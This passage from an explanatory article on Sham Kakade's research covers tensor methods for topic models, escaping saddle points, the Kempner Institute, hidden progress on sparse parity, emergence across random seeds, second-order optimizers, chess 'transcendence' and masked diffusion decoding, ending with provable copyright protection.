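Anandkumar and colleagues turned this into a general method. They arranged the frequencies of triples in a tensor, here a three-dimensional table. The method first uses the pair table to change coordinates so that the topics become perpendicular directions of length 1, a step called whitening. Whitening turns the pair table into the identity matrix. Any set of perpendicular directions of length 1 reproduces that matrix, so the pair table cannot identify the topics, but the tensor can because only one such set reproduces it.

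The tensor power method finds it. The method starts with a random direction, then repeatedly applies the tensor and rescales the result. If the topics are equally common, each step squares the direction's component along every topic. If the components along two topics are 0.8 and 0.6, their ratio grows from 1.33 to about 100 in four steps, whereas applying the identity matrix would leave it at 1.33. The direction soon points almost exactly at one topic. The algorithm then subtracts that topic and searches for the next one. Undoing the change of coordinates gives each topic's word probabilities and its share of the documents.

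Real data give only an estimate of the tensor, and the estimate may have no exact decomposition of this kind. Anandkumar and colleagues therefore run the procedure from many random starts and keep the best result. They proved that if the error in the tensor is small enough, the errors in the recovered directions are proportional to it and do not build up as the algorithm subtracts each topic.

The same approach covers several other models, after some adjustment to the statistics:

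- **Gaussian mixtures:** each data point belongs to one of several round clusters.
- **Latent Dirichlet allocation:** each document mixes several topics. The method needs to know in advance roughly how concentrated the mixtures are.
- **Hidden Markov models:** three successive observations are independent once the middle state is known. The method recovers the probabilities that the 2008 algorithm left hidden.

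All of this requires that every component has a positive share of the data and that none is a linear combination of the others, so a topic model, for example, can't have more topics than words. Anandkumar and colleagues call this condition mild in many applications. Researchers conjecture that learning is hard in general without it, though combining several observations can sometimes restore the condition.

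### Escaping saddle points

Spectral methods avoid getting stuck by replacing trial-and-error fitting with direct calculation. But most of machine learning relies on gradient descent, which stops wherever the gradient is zero. That point can be a minimum or a saddle point, where the function rises in some directions and falls in others.

The function x² − y² has a saddle point at the origin. Its gradient is (2x, −2y), so with a step size of 0.1, each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 0.8 and y by 1.2. Starting at x = 1 and y = 0, gradient descent moves toward the origin and stalls there, because y stays at 0. Changing y to 0.001 is enough to let it escape. After 38 more steps, y is larger than 1 and the function is falling quickly.

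In *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (2017), Chi Jin, Rong Ge, Praneeth Netrapalli, Kakade and Michael Jordan proved that such pushes work quickly even with a very large number of parameters. Their algorithm runs ordinary gradient descent until the gradient is small, then moves to a random point in a small ball around the current one. If the function has not fallen by a set amount after a set number of steps, the algorithm returns the point it was at before the push.

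The result is an approximate second-order stationary point, where the gradient is at most ε and the function does not curve downward steeply in any direction. The number of steps is of order

(1/ε²) × log⁴ d,

where d is the number of parameters, leaving out factors for the function's smoothness and starting value and other terms inside the logarithm. Gradient descent needs about 1/ε² steps just to reach a point with a small gradient, so escaping saddle points adds only the logarithmic factor. The best earlier bound for a method that uses only gradients grew as d³. Going from a million to a billion parameters multiplies d³ by a billion but log⁴ d by only about five. The factor is not small in itself, though: for a million parameters, log⁴ d is about 36,000.

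The hard part of the proof was showing that a random push rarely lands in a bad place. In the example, the bad places form a thin band around the line y = 0, but for other functions the band bends. Without needing to know the band's shape, Jin and colleagues showed that if two points in the ball are a small distance apart along the escape direction, at least one of them escapes. The band is therefore thin everywhere and fills only a tiny part of the ball.

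This kind of guarantee requires random pushes. Ordinary gradient descent from a random start almost always escapes saddle points eventually, but Du, Lee and colleagues showed in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (2017) that the time needed can grow exponentially. Jin, Kakade and their co-authors later extended the guarantee to SGD in *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019). Their bound on the number of steps is of order 1/ε⁴, so making ε ten times smaller increases the bound 10,000 times, compared with 100 times for full gradients.

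Jin and colleagues listed deep learning among the applications, but their theorem leaves much about it unexplained. It requires the gradient and the curvature to change smoothly, but many neural networks use functions with sharp corners. It guarantees a local minimum only if every saddle point has a direction of clear downward curvature, and a local minimum may still be a poor solution. They worked out one example in full, matrix factorization, where every local minimum is also global. For deep networks, they could only cite suggestions that most local minima are about as good as the best. The theorem also concerns only the function being minimized, so it does not explain why trained networks do well on new data.

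## Harvard: the Kempner Institute and the study of deep learning

Kakade took up his Harvard chair in January 2022, a month after the university named him co-director of the new Kempner Institute. Most of his best-known work since then concerns deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. His papers on the subject often combine proofs with experiments on models small enough to train hundreds of times.

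### The Kempner Institute

In December 2021 the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organization of Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, announced a $500 million gift to found the Kempner Institute. The money is spread over 15 years, according to Soshi's *Zuckerberg and Chan Share Vision for AI Research at Kempner Institute Launch*. It pays for ten new faculty posts, computing equipment and support for students. Kempner Institute's *Navigating the Kempner* lists Kakade and Bernardo Sabatini, a neurobiologist at Harvard Medical School, as the current co-directors.

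Sabatini said in an interview in Harvard SEAS's *New University-wide institute to integrate natural, artificial intelligence* that features of the brain might improve AI systems, and that mathematical theories of AI systems might help explain the brain. All of the institute's own work is computational, though it uses data from animal studies. At the September 2022 launch, the directors presented another goal, which Harvard Magazine's *Human and Machine Intelligence* describes as overcoming hurdles to artificial general intelligence. The term refers to systems that can learn as people do, for example by applying knowledge from one field in another.

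The institute's computing cluster opened in February 2023 with 144 A100 GPUs, chips used to train AI models, according to a timeline from the Kempner Institute. Later that year the institute began adding H100s, which train models about three times as fast, The Harvard Crimson (2023) reported. In November 2024 the cluster ranked 85th on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers and 32nd on the Green500, which ranks them by energy efficiency, according to the Kempner Institute's *Kempner AI Cluster*.

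In March 2026 the institute announced another 616 GPUs, for a total of 1,144. The upgrade, due for completion that spring, raises the cluster's speed to 1.79 billion billion operations per second. John (2026) reports in *Massive Increase of Computing Power for Kempner Institute at Harvard* that a single project can now use almost 400 of the newest chips without interrupting everyone else's work.

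### Public statements

In the 2021 interview, Kakade argued that universities need their own large-scale computing. He said that only the biggest industrial laboratories could afford much of the research on algorithms that need large amounts of data, but that companies have different objectives and academics were needed "to ask purely scientific questions". He also said, almost a year before the release of ChatGPT, that he found it "pretty stunning" that language models sometimes produced rich human language.

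Kakade added that it was important to be aware of AI's pitfalls as the systems improved. He said the institute would focus on scientific knowledge instead of deploying technology, and would consult scholars and policymakers on ethical questions.

In 2023 Kakade joined a $20 million institute for societal decision making, funded by the National Science Foundation and led by Carnegie Mellon University. He and Jeff Schneider of Carnegie Mellon lead its work on autonomous decision-making tools for disasters and public health. He said in the Kempner Institute's *Kakade to Co-Lead Autonomous Decision Research at New NSF AI Institute* (2023) that better decisions in such situations could save lives on a large scale. It is hard to find any statement of his own on AI risk, safety regulation or AI policy from 2023 to 2026, though a 2024 paper he co-wrote includes a short note on fears of superintelligence.

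### Hidden progress

The saddle point result explains how gradient descent can leave flat regions, but not what a neural network learns while its error is flat. Some networks show no improvement for most of their training and then learn a task quickly. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) studied this pattern in a problem called sparse parity. Kakade wrote the paper with Boaz Barak, Benjamin Edelman, Surbhi Goel, Eran Malach and Cyril Zhang.

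Each example in a sparse parity problem is a string of n random bits, of which only k matter. The label is "even" or "odd", depending on the number of 1s among those k bits. Suppose n is 50 and the relevant bits are the 4th, 17th and 31st. If they are 1, 0 and 1, the label is "even", whatever the other 47 bits are. The network gets the strings and labels and has to learn which bits matter.

In principle, a learner needs very little data. There are 19,600 possible sets of three bits, and each example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so 20 examples almost always leave only the right set. The difficulty is computational. A guess that uses bits 4, 17 and 32 is right exactly half the time, so a learner can't find the bits one by one by checking whether its accuracy improves.

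The statistical query model is a standard way to measure this difficulty. It covers algorithms that learn only from approximate averages over the data, much as gradient descent does. Any such algorithm needs on the order of nᵏ queries. Gaussian elimination, a method for solving linear equations, is much faster on perfect data but fails when some of the labels are wrong.

Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on problems with up to 30 bits, of which at most four were relevant. With a suitable step size, SGD solved each problem within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the trials. In most types of network, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped rapidly to zero.

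SGD does not appear to find the answer by searching at random. If it did, a few runs should succeed almost immediately, but none did in a million trials. The time to success also depended mostly on the network's starting weights, and much less on which random examples the network received.

The explanation is that the gradient contains a weak signal from the start. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, the label is the product of the relevant bits. A single artificial neuron with five inputs, two of them relevant, and all weights equal to 1 illustrates the signal. It outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and 0 otherwise. If the loss is minus the label times the output, an average gradient step of size α raises the two relevant weights by 0.1875α and lowers the other three by 0.0625α. This neuron cannot compute the parity, but its gradient already distinguishes the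 relevant bits from the others. The signal shrinks quickly as the problem grows, and detecting it takes roughly nᵏ⁻¹ examples.

To explain the sudden drop, Barak and colleagues analyzed a simplified network that multiplies together k weighted sums, each with one relevant input. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights. With k = 3 and all weights starting at 1, a relevant weight takes half a unit of time to reach 2, another quarter to reach 4, and another eighth to reach 8. The error barely moves until the relevant weights are large enough to outweigh all the irrelevant ones. They proved that, for large n, the simplified network's error stays at or above 49% for almost all of its training time.

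They also measured the largest change in any weight since the start of training. In their experiments, this change grew steadily while the error was still flat.

On small problems, the number of steps grew as n raised to a multiple of k, the same form as the theoretical minimum. Searching blindly through the possible weights would take time exponential in n. For n = 30 and k = 3, nᵏ is 27,000 and 2ⁿ is about a billion. SGD is therefore close to the limit but may not reach it. For the simplified network, the proven bound is about (n/k)²ᵏ⁻¹ steps, which is a fifth power when k is 3. In the experiments, the exponent got worse on larger problems. The proof for ordinary two-layer networks also needs batches of about nᵏ examples, although in practice SGD often succeeded with one example at a time.

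### Emergence and random seeds

Language models also show sudden jumps in ability as they get larger. Some researchers think that certain abilities need a minimum model size. Others think many of the jumps are an illusion caused by all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for nearly correct answers. Kakade co-wrote *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025), which proposed that chance plays a large part.

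Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers, the type of network used in most language models, in a range of sizes. Networks of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data. The networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size. If it rises from 40% to 60%, the most common outcome changes from failure to success, and someone who trains one model of each size may see a sudden jump. The two groups remained under a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot fully explain such jumps.

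Because training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, Zhao and colleagues took existing Qwen2.5 models, randomized parts of their final layers and trained them further, with 80 random seeds for each mix of data. When a tenth of the data came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups. One group scored near 0% because it had not learned the answer format, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored around 25% or higher. The split therefore mostly reflects whether the model learned the format, not how well it learned the subject matter.

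Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar randomness in language models trained from scratch. They used ten training runs at each of five Pythia model sizes. On a task that required repeating a sequence, all ten runs succeeded at 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average.

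Baherwani and colleagues traced the jumps to attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier word. When they took the model from just before a jump and gave it the attention patterns from just after, it gained most of the new ability. They saw the same kind of jump in a task closely related to sparse parity, in which each output bit is the parity of three out of 16 input bits. When they steered the network's attention toward the right bits, it learned smoothly and almost immediately.

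### Faster training

Kakade has also worked on optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into changes in a model's parameters. Adam, the most widely used optimizer for language models, divides each parameter's step by the recent typical size of its gradient. This works less well when the error depends on combinations of parameters. Suppose the error rises steeply when two parameters increase together, but only gently when one increases and the other decreases. Both parameters have gradients of similar size, so Adam cannot take longer steps in the gentle direction. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees gives each direction its own coordinate and step size.

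Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2024) introduced SOAP, which applies this idea to each layer of a network. It takes the rotation from an earlier optimizer, Shampoo. To save time, it updates the rotation only occasionally, but it runs Adam in the rotated coordinates at every step. On language models with 360 million and 660 million parameters, trained with large batches, SOAP needed over 40% fewer steps and 35% less time than AdamW, a common version of Adam. It was also about 20% better than Shampoo on both measures.

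Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, asked how much further such methods could go. They tested the full Gauss–Newton update,

θ ← θ − G⁻¹g,

where g is the gradient and G describes how the error curves, ignoring any curvature in the model itself. The formula has the same shape as the natural policy gradient, with G in place of the Fisher matrix. With very large batches, the full method reached a target error in 54 steps, compared with 292 for SOAP. A version that ignored interactions between layers took 78 steps, so it kept 214 of the 238 steps saved. Better methods may therefore be possible without tracking how the layers interact.

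The full method is impractical as an optimizer because each step involves solving a large optimization problem. Abreu and colleagues tested it only on models of up to 150 million parameters and presented it as a target for methods that need less computation.

### Transcendence

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model trained to imitate experts can sometimes perform better than any of them, which the paper calls "transcendence". Kakade was one of its eight authors.

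Zhang and colleagues trained transformers on Lichess chess games by players below a rating cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to predict the text of the game record without being given a board, the rules or the players' ratings. They then rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, counting a game as lost if the model failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

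The models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. A lead of 500 points corresponds to an expected score of roughly 95%. The model capped at 1500 did not outperform its training data.

The gains appeared only at low temperature. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely moves. At 1, the model picks moves with the probabilities it has learned, while near 0 it almost always picks the most likely one.

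Low temperature works like a majority vote. Suppose three players face positions with four legal moves, one of which is best. Each player always finds the best move in a different third of the positions and picks at random in the rest, so each plays the best move half the time. In any position, one player knows the best move and two guess, so the best move is chosen 50% of the time and each of the others about 17%. A model that copies these percentages plays the best move half the time, but one that always picks the most common move plays it every time.

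Zhang and colleagues proved that exact imitation cannot beat the best expert if all the experts contribute equally in every position, because the model's expected reward is then the average of theirs. At low enough temperatures, the model beats the best expert if and only if always making the experts' most common choice would beat that expert. A majority vote therefore doesn't help when most players make the same mistake.

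To find where the chess models improved, Zhang and colleagues adapted the performance difference lemma from Kakade's 2002 work with Langford. For the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, and by more than 5 points in some. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. Most of the benefit seems to come from avoiding blunders in a few important positions.

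Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because its training data was less diverse. They found that players' choices in common positions varied less as the rating cap rose. This fits the theory, but the comparison covers only three data sets and leaves out most middle-game positions, because almost all of them occur only once.

The paper ends with the note on superintelligence, in which Zhang and colleagues wrote that removing errors in this way gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the reach of human experts. The note covers only this effect, and other training methods can produce programs that surpass human experts, as with AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself.

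### Decoding order and copyright

*Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (Kim, Shah and colleagues, 2025) also reported a large gain from changing how a trained model produces its output. Kakade and his co-authors studied masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in words or symbols hidden at random positions. These models have to learn far more kinds of prediction than most language models, which learn only to predict the next word from the ones before it. Kim and colleagues showed that some of the predictions that masked diffusion models must learn can be computationally intractable even for simple data.

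The model's advantage is that it can fill in the blanks in any order. In a Sudoku puzzle, some cells are hard to fill until their neighbors are known. A model that filled the cells in random order solved fewer than 7% of puzzles. When Kim and colleagues used the model's predicted probabilities to choose the next cell, the same model solved almost 90%, with no further training. It outperformed a conventional model that had seven times as many parameters and had been taught a good order for filling the cells.

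The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at ICML in 2025. The value of a free order for language is still debated. *The Flexibility Trap: Rethinking the Value of Arbitrary Order in Diffusion Language Models* was one of two papers to win the award the next year (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*).

*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) proposed a guarantee that, for some chosen k, no output is more than 2ᵏ times as likely as it would be from a model trained without the copyrighted work. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proved that a model can meet this standard and still let users extract training data word for word, for example through a series of prompts. Other critics object that the standard rests on a misreading of copyright law or would be impractical to apply.
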